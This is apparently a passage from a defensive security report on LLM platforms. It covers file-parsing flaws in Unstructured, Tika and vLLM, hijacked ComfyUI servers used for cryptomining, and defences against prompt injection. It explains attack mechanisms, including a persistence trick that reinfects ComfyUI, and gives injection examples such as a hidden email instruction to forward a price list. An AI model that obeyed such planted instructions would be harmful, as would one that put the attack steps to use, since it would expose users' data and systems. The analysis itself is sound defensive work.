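Severity scores are also inconsistent. OSV lists a score of 5.3 for the redirect flaw fixed in version 0.6.27 and 8.5 for the later group of redirect flaws, although both let a logged-in user reach internal services. The scores come from different organisations and use different versions of CVSS, so adding or averaging them would make little sense.

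The maintainers' defence is weaker when judged by the content of the advisories, which is more informative than their number. Scrutiny explains why people found the flaws, but not why the repairs were so narrow. GitLab's list repeatedly describes a new flaw as a way round an earlier fix. In one case outside the services discussed here, Open WebUI tried to stop path traversal by decoding an encoded path up to eight times, and a researcher got through by encoding it nine times. The redirect flaws followed the same pattern, as the maintainers repaired one piece of code and left the same fault in others.

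Radical Notion reports that the most common types of flaw were missing permission checks, scripts that run in another user's browser, access through someone else's identifier, and SSRF. These are familiar problems in web applications, and programmers know how to prevent them, but each service added to a platform creates more places where they can forget to. The later repairs in 0.11.0 were broader, covering every request from the Playwright browser and every standard way of embedding an IPv4 address in an IPv6 one. Their breadth is better evidence of improvement than a fall in the number of advisories would be.

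None of the 176 records appears in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. This is mildly reassuring, but the catalogue includes only confirmed cases, and many Open WebUI servers run inside private networks where an employee's misuse would look like ordinary activity. A company deciding whether to use the platform would learn more by checking how quickly it could install new versions, because each fix protects only the servers where it has been installed.

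## Unstructured and vLLM: files that attack the software that decodes them

Much of the code that opens files on an LLM platform comes from outside packages that the platform's developers may never have read. Two examples are Unstructured, a library that turns documents into text for retrieval, and vLLM, a server that runs language models and decodes the images, video and sound sent to them. The files described here make the software do something its programmers never intended, whereas hidden text in a PDF relies on the extractor working correctly. These files do their damage before the model reads anything, so the attacks don't depend on the model following instructions.

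### An attachment's name becomes a path

Outlook can save an email as a single .msg file containing the message, the names of the sender and recipients, and any attachments. *DESTRUCTURED* (Attias, 2026) explains how Unstructured handled these files before version 0.18.18. The library extracted the text of the message, then saved each attachment in a temporary folder, worked out its file type and extracted its text too. Attias works for Cyera, the security company that discovered the flaw (CVE-2025-64712).

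The library saved each attachment at a path made by joining the temporary folder's location to the attachment's original name. Whoever makes the .msg file can choose that name. If the name contained steps up to parent folders, the library wrote the attachment somewhere else on the server, so an attacker could control both where the file went and what was in it. The library saved the attachment before checking its type, so the attachment didn't have to be a document.

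Open WebUI had a similar flaw in how it handled the names of uploaded recordings. The flaw in Unstructured was easier to overlook because the dangerous name was inside the uploaded file. A platform could have given every upload a safe random name and still passed the .msg file to a library that used the name inside it without checking it.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026), a copy of the official record, gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8. Every version before 0.18.18 counts as affected, although OSV's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026) doesn't identify the change that introduced the flaw.

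### When a written file becomes a running program

To run code on a server by writing files to it, an attacker has to create or replace a file that another program will later run or trust. Attias's examples are startup scripts, scheduled jobs, the list of keys accepted for remote login and, on some web servers, pages that contain code. He writes that being able to write any file "almost always leads to code execution".

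This seems too strong, because the operating system still limits which files the library can change. Attias's example replaces the remote-login keys of root, the account with full control of the machine, which works only if the library runs as root and the machine accepts remote logins. A service that runs under a restricted account with no remote login is harder to take over, though an attacker might still replace the application's code or damage other users' files. The official record lists only the ability to write files, and Attias's summary lists code execution as a potential result.

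### How the library reaches applications

According to Attias, 87 per cent of the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies by revenue, rely on Unstructured, and it gets more than 4 million downloads a month. Both figures are Cyera's own claims, and Attias doesn't explain how the 87 per cent was calculated. The download count is a poor guide to the number of installations, because automated systems often download the same package again each time they rebuild an application.

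Applications can also use Unstructured without their developers choosing it, because LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building LLM applications, have functions that call it. Attias found about 10,000 files on GitHub that use Unstructured directly and about 100,000 that use LangChain's collection of document loaders. The second figure overstates the flaw's reach, because the collection also includes loaders that don't depend on Unstructured. Applications that use Unstructured are exposed only if they process Outlook messages.

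Attias also says Open WebUI uses Unstructured by default. Open WebUI supports several extraction programs, so an operator would need to check which one handles each file type. Attias acknowledges that it is hard to measure how many systems the flaw affected.

Unstructured.io, the company behind the library, released the fix on 7 November 2025, nine days after Cyera reported the flaw. But the public record didn't appear until 4 February 2026. The company told Cyera that it was waiting for large customers to update the copies they ran themselves. It published the record only after Attias, partly out of concern for the library's other users, had said he would go public on 8 February.

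The delay gave large companies almost three months to update before the details appeared, but it left small teams using the free library without a public CVE record from which to learn of the flaw. As with Open WebUI, an attacker could have found the flaw by comparing the public code before and after the fix.

### Web addresses that nobody checked

Unstructured can also fetch a document from a web address. OSV's *CVE-2026-71428* (2026) describes an SSRF flaw in three of the functions that do this. Unlike Open WebUI, whose address checks had gaps, these functions did not check the address, so an attacker could make the server request an internal page or a cloud metadata service. Unstructured then returned the response as the text of a document.

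The flaw scored 9.3. An attacker can exploit it only if the application lets outsiders choose the address, so an application that processes only uploaded files isn't exposed. CraftedSignal's *Server-Side Request Forgery in Unstructured URL Partitioning* (2026) notes that agent frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex widely use the library to read web addresses. That use is riskier, particularly if an agent follows links in other people's documents.

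SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-71428* dates the flaw to version 0.4.7, from February 2023, about three and a half years before the record appeared on 20 August 2026. An operator who had promptly installed 0.18.18 to stop the file-writing attack would still have had this flaw.

The sources also disagree about which versions are safe. SecureLayer7 says the flaw affects versions up to 0.22.x, while OSV also lists 0.23.0 and 0.23.1 and gives 0.24.0 as the fixed version. OSV's range matches the official description, so operators should upgrade to at least 0.24.0.

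### A PDF form that can read the server's files

Apache Tika also extracts text from documents. MITRE's official CVE record, *CVE-2025-66516* (2025), describes a flaw in Tika that an attacker could exploit with a PDF. A PDF can contain a form in XFA, a format based on XML, which is a general language for structured data. An XML document can define a short name, called an external entity, for content that the software loads from a file or an address.

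External entities are useful in documents from a trusted source. If the software also loads them for a stranger's PDF, it may copy one of the server's own files into the document's text or send a request to an internal address. This is XML external entity (XXE) injection, which SecurityWeek reports can lead to information leaks, SSRF, denial of service (making a service unavailable) or remote code execution. On an LLM platform, an attacker who uploaded the PDF might get the copied file's contents by asking the assistant for the document's text.

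The Apache Software Foundation first disclosed the flaw in August 2025 as CVE-2025-54988 and named Tika's PDF module as the affected package. *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025) corrected this on 4 December. The PDF module was the entry point, but the faulty code was in another package, tika-core. Anyone who had upgraded only the PDF module was still vulnerable and needed tika-core 3.2.2 or later. The first report had also overlooked the older 1.x versions, which keep the PDF parser in a different package.

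For more than three months, an operator could have followed the advisory and remained exposed. A security scanner that only compared installed packages with the August record could also have missed the vulnerability.

The flaw has at least three severity scores. SecurityWeek reported 10, OSV's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) shows 9.8, and the official record now has Apache's score of 8.4. The last two differ only in how they classify the attacker's access. With everything else fixed at the values that both use, CVSS 3.1 gives

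$$5.87+4.57\,V$$

where $V$ is 0.85 for an attack over a network and 0.55 for one that starts on the machine itself. The results are 9.76 and 8.39, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8 and 8.4. Apache's choice makes sense for a library that opens a file already on the computer. But an LLM platform that accepts uploads receives the file over the network, so its operator should use the higher score.

### A video that takes over the model server

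The attack on vLLM combined two flaws in different pieces of software. The first made the second much easier to exploit.

Operating systems load parts of a program at random locations in memory, a protection called address space layout randomisation (ASLR). An attacker who can overwrite memory then has to guess where the useful parts are, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

vLLM weakened this protection through an error message. When someone sent it an invalid image, the image library Pillow produced an error that included a memory address, and vLLM returned the message to the sender. MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-22778, says this cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about eight. At one guess a second, trying every possibility would have taken about 127 years without the leak and eight seconds with it.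 If every attempt has a one-in-eight chance, an attacker who can keep trying after each crash has a 74 per cent chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

The second flaw was in the video decoder. Many videos store brightness at full resolution and colour at half the resolution in each direction, so the decoder sets aside only a quarter as much memory for each colour layer as for the brightness layer. JPEG 2000, an image format that some videos use for their frames, lets the file specify which layer is which. The decoder didn't check this information, so a crafted video could make it write the brightness layer into the space for colour. Three-quarters of the data spilled into the neighbouring memory. An attacker who controlled what this data overwrote could make the server run a command.

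OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) explains how an attacker could deliver the video. vLLM accepts requests that include a video's web address, downloads the file and decodes it for the model. A default installation has no login, so anyone who could reach the server could send such a request. Setting an access key did not prevent this, because one route processed the video before checking the key.

The advisory states, "Deployments not serving a video model are not affected." This presumably refers to the full attack, since vLLM leaked the memory address when handling images. Many companies keep vLLM behind another application, where strangers can't contact it directly, but they could still be exposed if that application passed on users' video links.

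vLLM 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* says that several Red Hat AI products could be affected and that no workaround met the company's standards for ease of use and stability. Operators who could do without video could have avoided the full attack by switching off the video model until they upgraded.

The maintainers had added code to remove memory addresses from error messages, but only in the part of vLLM that imitates OpenAI's interface. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), published in July, reports that the addresses still leaked through the part that imitates Anthropic's. This leak scored only 5.3, because an address is of little use without another flaw that overwrites memory.

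### The decoder inside the package inside the server

vLLM's developers didn't write the faulty video decoder. vLLM used OpenCV, an image and video library, and OpenCV came with its own copy of FFmpeg, a collection of media decoders. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) shows that the FFmpeg flaw became public on 9 September 2025, almost five months before vLLM's advisory. Red Hat confirms that the attack on vLLM depends on it.

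An administrator who updated the server's main copy of FFmpeg after the September warning might not have realized that OpenCV was still using its own copy. To find that copy, the administrator would have needed an inventory that listed the contents of each package as well as its name.

Even operating-system suppliers don't always repair an inherited flaw. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists a fix for its 24.04 release, but Ubuntu left the flaw in 22.04, 20.04 and 18.04 because adapting the repair would have required overly intrusive changes. Large changes to old software can break other things, but leaving the flaw in place means it can remain on machines whose owners install every update they are offered.

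Researchers are still finding similar flaws in FFmpeg. JFrog's *PixelSmash* (2026) describes one that could let a 50-kilobyte media file crash the program or run code. SC Media explains that two parts of FFmpeg calculated the height of the colour layers differently, so one reserved less memory than the other needed. The flaw resembles the one that affected vLLM, but code execution is possible only in specific cases. FFmpeg 8.1.2 fixed the flaw.

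Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RXSADDFE* reports another memory flaw, which the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found in FFmpeg's decoder for GoToMeeting recordings. This flaw makes the program read, rather than write, just beyond its reserved memory. Either flaw threatens an LLM platform only if its copy of FFmpeg includes the affected decoder and the platform passes untrusted files to it.

Accepting every format FFmpeg can read is therefore an unnecessary risk for a platform. Few people need an assistant to process video with JPEG 2000 frames, but anyone who sent such a video could make the JPEG 2000 decoder run.

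### Recordings that use up the memory

An attacker can also stop a service without taking control of it. vLLM's documentation says its speech-to-text service rejects audio files larger than 25 MB by default. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) explains that the server loaded the whole upload into memory before checking its size. A 10 GB file could therefore use about 10 GB of memory before vLLM rejected it.

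According to Rapid7, the server could slow down or crash, depending on the deployment's resource limits. If another program in front of vLLM refused large uploads, the file would never reach the vulnerable code. Version 0.24.0 fixed the flaw, which first appeared in 0.22.0.

Checking the size earlier doesn't help if a small file expands when the server decodes it. Corgea's *vLLM* describes this separate flaw, CVE-2026-54233. A 25 MB recording, which vLLM would accept, could expand to about 14.9 GB. A platform therefore needs to limit the size of the upload and, during decoding, the size of the decoded audio.

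Video and images caused similar problems. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2302* (2026) describes requests that could exhaust vLLM's memory by including too many video frames. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) describes how a single-pixel image could crash the server, but only when it was running models built on the Idefics3 vision design. A file-size limit would not have stopped that attack.

The official score for the oversized-audio flaw is 6.5, on the assumption that the attacker has an account. The advisory for the video attack does not make that assumption, because vLLM has no login by default. Without it, the audio flaw would score 7.5. The flaw is therefore more serious than its official score indicates for an operator who left vLLM open to the network.

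### High scores and little evidence of attacks

A CVSS score doesn't measure how many installations have the necessary settings or whether criminals are interested in the flaw. Two other sources help with the second question. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) records in many CVE entries whether it knows of attacks or a public demonstration. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

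| Flaw | CVSS score | What the deployment must do | CISA's note on exploitation | EPSS estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured file write | 9.8 | Process outsiders' Outlook files | None, 4 February 2026 | 0.67%, October 2026 |
| Unstructured SSRF | 9.3 | Let outsiders choose a web address | Not found | 0.25% |
| vLLM video attack | 9.8 | Serve a video model | None, 3 February 2026 | 1.08% |
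| vLLM oversized audio | 6.5 | Offer speech-to-text | Not found | Not found |
| Tika PDF form | 8.4 or 9.8 | Extract text from outsiders' PDFs | Public demonstration, 15 January 2026 | Not found |

The EPSS figures for the vLLM attack come from Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-22778*, and those for the SSRF flaw come from CraftedSignal. All three estimates are low. An estimate of 0.67 per cent means that attackers would try to exploit about seven of every 1,000 such flaws in a given month. Unstructured's file-write flaw had a CVSS score close to the maximum, but its EPSS estimate was higher than those of only about half the flaws that EPSS covers.

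In its notes on exploitation, CISA recorded "none" for the Unstructured file write less than two hours after the public record appeared, and for the vLLM attack less than a day after. Those notes show that CISA knew of no attacks at the time, but they don't rule out later ones. Orca Security also found no confirmed attacks on vLLM, but pointed out that the technical details were public. SecureLayer7 says a working demonstration of the Unstructured SSRF flaw is public too.

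Attacks on these packages could also be hard to recognise. A company that finds an unauthorised program on its server may never trace it to an email attachment that a library opened weeks earlier. Even if the company knows that its document assistant was attacked, it may not know that Unstructured was involved.

An operator should therefore consider its own deployment before the severity score. The two flaws rated 9.8 in their official records are not equally urgent for a company that reads customers' Outlook files but runs no video model. The company should treat the Unstructured upgrade as urgent, even with no known attacks, because any customer could send a malicious file. The vLLM upgrade can wait for routine maintenance, as long as nobody enables a video model before then.

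## ComfyUI: hijacked image-generation servers

Criminals have taken over ComfyUI servers and used them to mine cryptocurrency. They found servers whose control interface was open to the internet and used it to run their own programs, without planting anything for a model to read.

ComfyUI is an open-source image generator that runs models such as Stable Diffusion. Connecting it to an LLM platform such as Open WebUI lets users request images in the same chat they use for text. The operator can choose the image model and avoid paying an outside provider for each image. Because image models need a powerful graphics card, ComfyUI often runs on a separate machine, which may be rented from a cloud company.

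### Extensions that run code

ComfyUI had more than 1,300 available extensions when the security company Snyk examined it in 2024. Snyk's *Don’t Get Too Comfortable* explains that an extension usually adds nodes written in Python, and that ComfyUI runs every Python file in its extensions folder when it starts. Anyone who can put a Python file in that folder can therefore run code on the server the next time ComfyUI starts.

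Some extensions include nodes that run Python code supplied as text, which is convenient for someone working alone on their own computer because they don't have to install anything further. ComfyUI also accepts workflows from other programs, such as Open WebUI. Anyone who can send a workflow to a server with one of these nodes can include Python code for the server to run.

ComfyUI has no built-in login or permissions. Its community advises operators to put it behind a reverse proxy, a server that can check who sent a request before passing it on. Without this or a similar restriction, anyone who can reach the ComfyUI server can use it just as the owner can.

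Snyk also found extensions that unintentionally let attackers run code. ComfyUI-Impact-Pack had a path traversal flaw that let an attacker upload a Python file into the extensions folder. ComfyUI-Bmad-Nodes evaluated text from an input box as code, and its filter for dangerous words was easy to bypass. Impact-Pack's developers removed the faulty endpoint, but Bmad-Nodes' developers didn't respond to Snyk.

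Similar flaws are still appearing. In November 2026, Japan's public vulnerability database, JVN (2026), relayed a warning that another extension, ComfyUI-Easy-Use, has a path traversal flaw that attackers can exploit without logging in. 日本時事新聞's *画像生成AI「ComfyUI」の拡張機能に欠陥 認証なしで任意のコード実行のおそれ* (2026) reports that the flaw affects versions up to 1.4.1 and could let attackers run code remotely.

### The mining campaign

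In March 2026 Censys, a company that maps internet-reachable servers, found an attacker's tools in a folder that anyone could open. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026), published in April, reconstructs the attacker's campaign from the tools and their logs.

The attacker had lists of addresses belonging to Amazon, Google and Oracle's cloud services. A scanner checked them for ComfyUI servers every three to four hours. When it found one, it requested the list of available nodes, which ComfyUI provides to any caller. If the list included a node known to execute Python, the scanner sent a workflow containing the attacker's code.

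If there was no such node, the scanner looked for ComfyUI-Manager, an extension that installs other extensions and often comes with ComfyUI, and used it to install a package. Sometimes this was a genuine extension with a code-running node. In other cases it was a package the attacker had written, which contained no nodes and ran the malicious code during installation. Most of the successful attacks in the log Censys recovered used an attacker-written package.

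By 2024 the manager had a security level that should have made this harder, because by default it allowed only listed extensions. Its developers later tightened the default. Censys doesn't explain why so many servers still accepted the attacker's package, but the most likely reasons are old versions of the manager and operators who had lowered the security level. The manager has also had flaws. Pentest-Tools.com's *ComfyUI-Manager < 3.39.2* lists one from January 2026 that let an attacker inject settings into the manager's configuration.

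Once the attacker's code was running, it downloaded programs that mined Monero on the server's processor and Conflux on its graphics card. It also killed rival miners and changed one competing botnet's settings so that the botnet paid the new attacker. The toolkit included a script for turning servers into proxies, which relay other people's internet traffic and hide where it came from. The attacker's dashboard could list these proxies for export, so Censys suspects that the attacker planned to sell access to them. The evidence for the mining is better, since the attacker's account at a mining pool went from earning nothing on 11 March to earning money by 28 March.

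The scanner deleted ComfyUI's record of past workflows to hide the attack. A newer version also installed a fake extension called "GPU Performance Monitor", which reported the graphics card's name but also downloaded the malware again every six hours. The scanner put another copy of the attack in the workflow that ComfyUI loads by default. If an administrator deleted the miner and restarted the server, the server would therefore have been infected again.

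### How many servers?

Censys found more than 1,000 ComfyUI servers exposed to the internet, after excluding honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. This is the number of servers an attacker could try to hijack, not the number of victims. The Hacker News and heise online's *ComfyUI servers* (2026) both correctly describe the servers as accessible or exposed.

The best evidence on victims comes from the attacker's own files for one scanning cycle.

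| What the scanner recorded | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses scanned, from a list of 105,210 | About 6,400 |
| Servers running ComfyUI | 624 |
| Servers with ComfyUI-Manager | 359 |
| Servers classed as vulnerable | 214 |
| Servers that already had a usable extension | 80 |
| Attacks logged as successful | 97 |

The 97 successes are 16 per cent of the ComfyUI servers found. Some of those servers were probably decoys, because the attacker's logs record many encounters with honeypots. About one in ten of the scanned addresses had ComfyUI. At that rate, the whole list of 105,210 addresses would include more than 10,000 ComfyUI servers, ten times Censys's count, so the scanned addresses can't have been typical of the list.

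Censys checked some of the servers the attacker had classed as vulnerable. Many were open, and several appeared to have the risky nodes, but others required a login. The scanner may have misjudged those, or their owners may have secured them afterwards. Nobody has published a total for the campaign. It could be well above 97, since the scanner ran several times a day, but later cycles would have attacked some of the same servers again.

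### NadMesh and the search for cloud keys

*NadMesh Botnet Analysis*, published in July 2026 by XLab, the research team of the Chinese security company QiAnXin, describes a botnet whose operator used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find servers running ComfyUI, Open WebUI, Ollama and other AI software. The operator put these servers near the front of the queue for scanning. On each machine it took over, the malware looked for credentials more valuable than computing time, namely cloud access keys and tokens that control Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers.

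A stolen key can be far more useful to an attacker than the machine it came from, because it may give access to a company's storage and other servers. In 2024, Snyk researchers used an extension to run code on ComfyDeploy, a company that hosts ComfyUI for customers, and found Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys in the machine's settings. ComfyDeploy revoked them promptly.

The NadMesh operator's dashboard claimed 3,811 unique AWS keys. No outsider has verified that figure, and The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) notes that other numbers on the dashboard contradict one another. It showed 17,700 deployments in total but 95,700 in the previous day, and gave the number of active bots as both 16 and 12. XLab's sensors are a more trustworthy measure of the botnet's activity, though not of stolen keys. By early July they were detecting about 139 addresses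 a day spreading the malware.

There is little evidence that the NadMesh botnet broke into ComfyUI servers. XLab's table of the botnet's attack methods includes none specific to ComfyUI. Of the attack traffic XLab observed, 30 per cent targeted Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, and 22 per cent targeted Jenkins, which builds and tests software.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, ran the malware in an isolated laboratory. Datadog Security Labs' *N4D Mesh Controller* (2026) reports that the malware contacted a simulated ComfyUI service, including the address that accepts workflows, but the researchers didn't see it exploit ComfyUI. Their imitation of the operator's server never assigned the malware any tasks, so they could have missed an attack that needed the operator's command. The botnet could also have entered an exposed ComfyUI machine through Docker, if the machine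 was running Docker without a login.

### A flaw in ComfyUI itself

An operator who installs no extensions can still be at risk. According to *CVE-2026-68771 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, ComfyUI 0.23.0 has a file-loading flaw that attackers can exploit without logging in. The LoadTrainingDataset node loads files in Python's pickle format, which can contain commands that run when the file is loaded. An attacker can upload such a file through the image upload endpoint, then submit a workflow that makes the node load it.

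IONIX's *CVE-2026-68771*, a notice from a security vendor, says the node is built into ComfyUI and that the flaw affects version 0.23.0 and all earlier versions. The official record lists only 0.23.0 as affected, and it listed no fixed version when it was published on 31 July 2026. VulnCheck, which contributed the record, gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3.

As in the attacks on Unstructured and vLLM, a malicious file makes the software run a program. But the attacker needs access to ComfyUI's control interface to upload the file and start the workflow, so restricting that access protects against both this flaw and the mining campaign, at least when the attacker is an outsider.

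### AI risk or ordinary misconfiguration?

Censys compares the mining campaign to earlier attacks on Jenkins servers that required no login, where attackers ran miners as if they were ordinary software builds. The campaign has little to do with how AI models behave, so replacing the image model with a safer one would have made no difference.

Node-RED, a tool for connecting devices and online services, is an even closer parallel. Its users also build workflows from nodes in a browser, and one of its standard nodes runs commands. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploit critical Node-RED flaw to deploy Linux bot and backdoors (CVE-2026-58115)* (2026) describes an attacker who sent unprotected servers a workflow that downloaded malware as soon as it arrived. Node-RED is common in factories and home automation, and the attack didn't involve AI.

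Still, AI has made this old mistake more profitable, because image generation needs the same graphics cards that miners want. It has probably also made the mistake more common. In *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar, 2026), a researcher at the internet company Akamai writes that teams often put experimental AI tools on networks without proper firewalls or separation from other systems. He recommends basic security measures and argues that criminals want AI servers mainly for conventional crime.

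Other campaigns support his claim. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes a campaign in which most victims appeared to run vulnerable versions of AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama, though hundreds ran a PDF converter. TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers stayed up* reports that Cybernews researchers found 98 Open WebUI servers that required no login, 45 of which attackers had already compromised.

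The term "misconfiguration" blames only the operator, which seems unfair when the software has no login to switch on. Developers can add one. Datadog notes that Ray, a program for spreading AI work across many machines, was meant for controlled networks and had no defence against strangers who submitted jobs. Its developers later added optional authentication. If ComfyUI required a password whenever it accepted connections from other machines, a forgotten firewall rule would be much less dangerous.

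### What changes for the platform

Attaching ComfyUI to a platform can expose it to the internet. If the two run on separate machines, ComfyUI has to accept connections over the network, and on a rented cloud machine with a public address and no firewall, it may accept them from anyone. The platform's login doesn't protect ComfyUI, because an attacker can connect to the ComfyUI server directly.

Someone who controls that server can see the prompts the platform sends and any pictures users submit for editing, and could change the images that come back. Nobody has reported this happening. However, the mining malware used login keys found on the server to spread to other machines, and an April update also searched the local network for Docker and Redis (a database) services that required no login. An attacker could therefore reach company documents through an image generator on the same network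 as the knowledge base.

The same update gave the miner exclusive use of the graphics card. Users might notice the attack only when their images stopped arriving, and the operator might mistake it for a fault in the platform.

heise online recommends keeping ComfyUI on a private network, which stops strangers from contacting it directly. A platform user might still reach it through an SSRF flaw like those in Open WebUI. But most of those flaws only let a user fetch pages, and running a workflow requires a different kind of request.

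The image prompt is another possible route of attack. Because the language model normally writes it, an instruction planted in a document could influence the prompt sent to ComfyUI. Usually the worst result would be an unwanted picture. But if the operator's workflow passes the prompt through a node that evaluates text as code, like the ones Snyk found, the attacker could run code on the server. There are no reports of such an attack, and it would need an unusual workflow. An operator can rule it out by checking which nodes receive the prompt before connecting the workflow to the platform.

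## Defences and what they have been shown to stop

A firewall would have kept strangers away from ComfyUI, but it can't block an instruction planted in an email that the platform is supposed to read. Operators can make the model less likely to follow the instruction, or limit what happens if it does. They also have to protect the stored passages and the software that opens files, because attacks on these can succeed without any instruction to the model.

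### Training and filtering

Many platforms label retrieved text as data, for instance with XML tags. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's version, spotlighting, which the company combines with its detection product, Prompt Shields. David C is wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

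The PromptGuard filter discards the documents it flags, along with any information in them that the user needed. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that under one attack, an agent protected by PromptGuard completed only 16.19 per cent of users' tasks, although the filter blocked slightly more attacks than a rival defence. An attacker who can't steal anything could therefore still disrupt the assistant by adding a suspicious sentence to an email it needs.

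Developers also attack their models with automated tools, keep the planted instructions that work, and retrain the models to resist them. A larger collection of attacks doesn't always give a better defence. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282.

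The researchers retrained the model on each collection separately, then tried three attacks that neither version had been trained on. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the version trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other version in 11. The test was small, and the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. But the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups.

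They blame this at least partly on attack tools that reuse one successful trick, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task. Both tools include checks to encourage variety, but the checks measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters. A company's claim to have trained on thousands of attacks therefore means little unless it also reports how many different techniques those attacks used.

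The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, a public collection of everyday agent tasks, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Without an attack, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more tasks than the original, 64.95 per cent compared with 61.86 per cent. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 weak tasks. In general, attacks succeed far more often when attackers can revise their text after each failure than when tests use a fixed set of attacks.

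### Injection tests in system cards

AI companies publish some of their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports that the model's largest gains over Opus 4.8 in the company's agent tests were in resistance to prompt injection. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the company's agent tests, so resisting planted text and refusing a harmful request are separate abilities.

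*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives results from an indirect injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
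| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The tenfold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that an operator's choice of model matters a great deal. Opus 5's result is therefore a poor guide to platforms that run other models.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's tests include its safeguards unless the system card states otherwise, so this result probably applies to the model and its filters together. The true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2 per cent.

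VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards cut the success rate of attempts to hijack the previous model, Opus 4.8, from 31.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent when its browser agent reasoned at length before acting. With extended reasoning off and the safeguards on, no attempts succeeded across 129 environments.

Success rates also depend heavily on what the model is doing. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reports that when the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. If the attempts had been independent, ten would have been enough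 to pass 80 per cent without safeguards, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others.

OpenAI's published figures are harder to interpret. Its GPT-5.5 card reports only tests of known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that a later model scored 97.13 per cent for robustness to indirect attacks, which implies that about one in 35 succeeded. The model scored 99.99 per cent against instructions typed directly into the chat. The indirect score isn't comparable with the Gray Swan results, which come from a different test. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reviews the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released after Opus 5.5.

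### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A platform can instead assume that a model will sometimes follow planted instructions, and prevent those instructions from determining any of the system's actions. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. As *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises it, a privileged model handles only trusted instructions, and a quarantined model handles untrusted data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step, enforces rules about how the system may use each piece of data. The Dual LLM pattern is an earlier, less formal version of the idea.

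Suppose an employee asks an assistant built this way to send Maria the delivery date from a supplier's latest email. The system could work as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the request but not the email. It writes a plan to find the supplier's latest email, extract the delivery date and send the date to Maria.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and gives it to the quarantined model, which has no tools.
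3. The quarantined model returns a date, and the interpreter labels it as coming from the supplier.
4. The interpreter checks that its rules allow text from the supplier to go to Maria, then sends the message.

If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the company's price list to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it. But the model can't send anything, and no step in the plan opens the price list. The hidden text could still make the model return a false date, which Maria would receive. CaMeL's claim of provable security therefore covers what the system does with data, but not whether the data are true.

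The labels come from information-flow control, a technique for tracking where data may go. Let $A(x)$ be the set of people who may read a piece of data $x$. If the system makes a new text $z$ out of $x$ and $y$, then

$$A(z)=A(x)\cap A(y)$$

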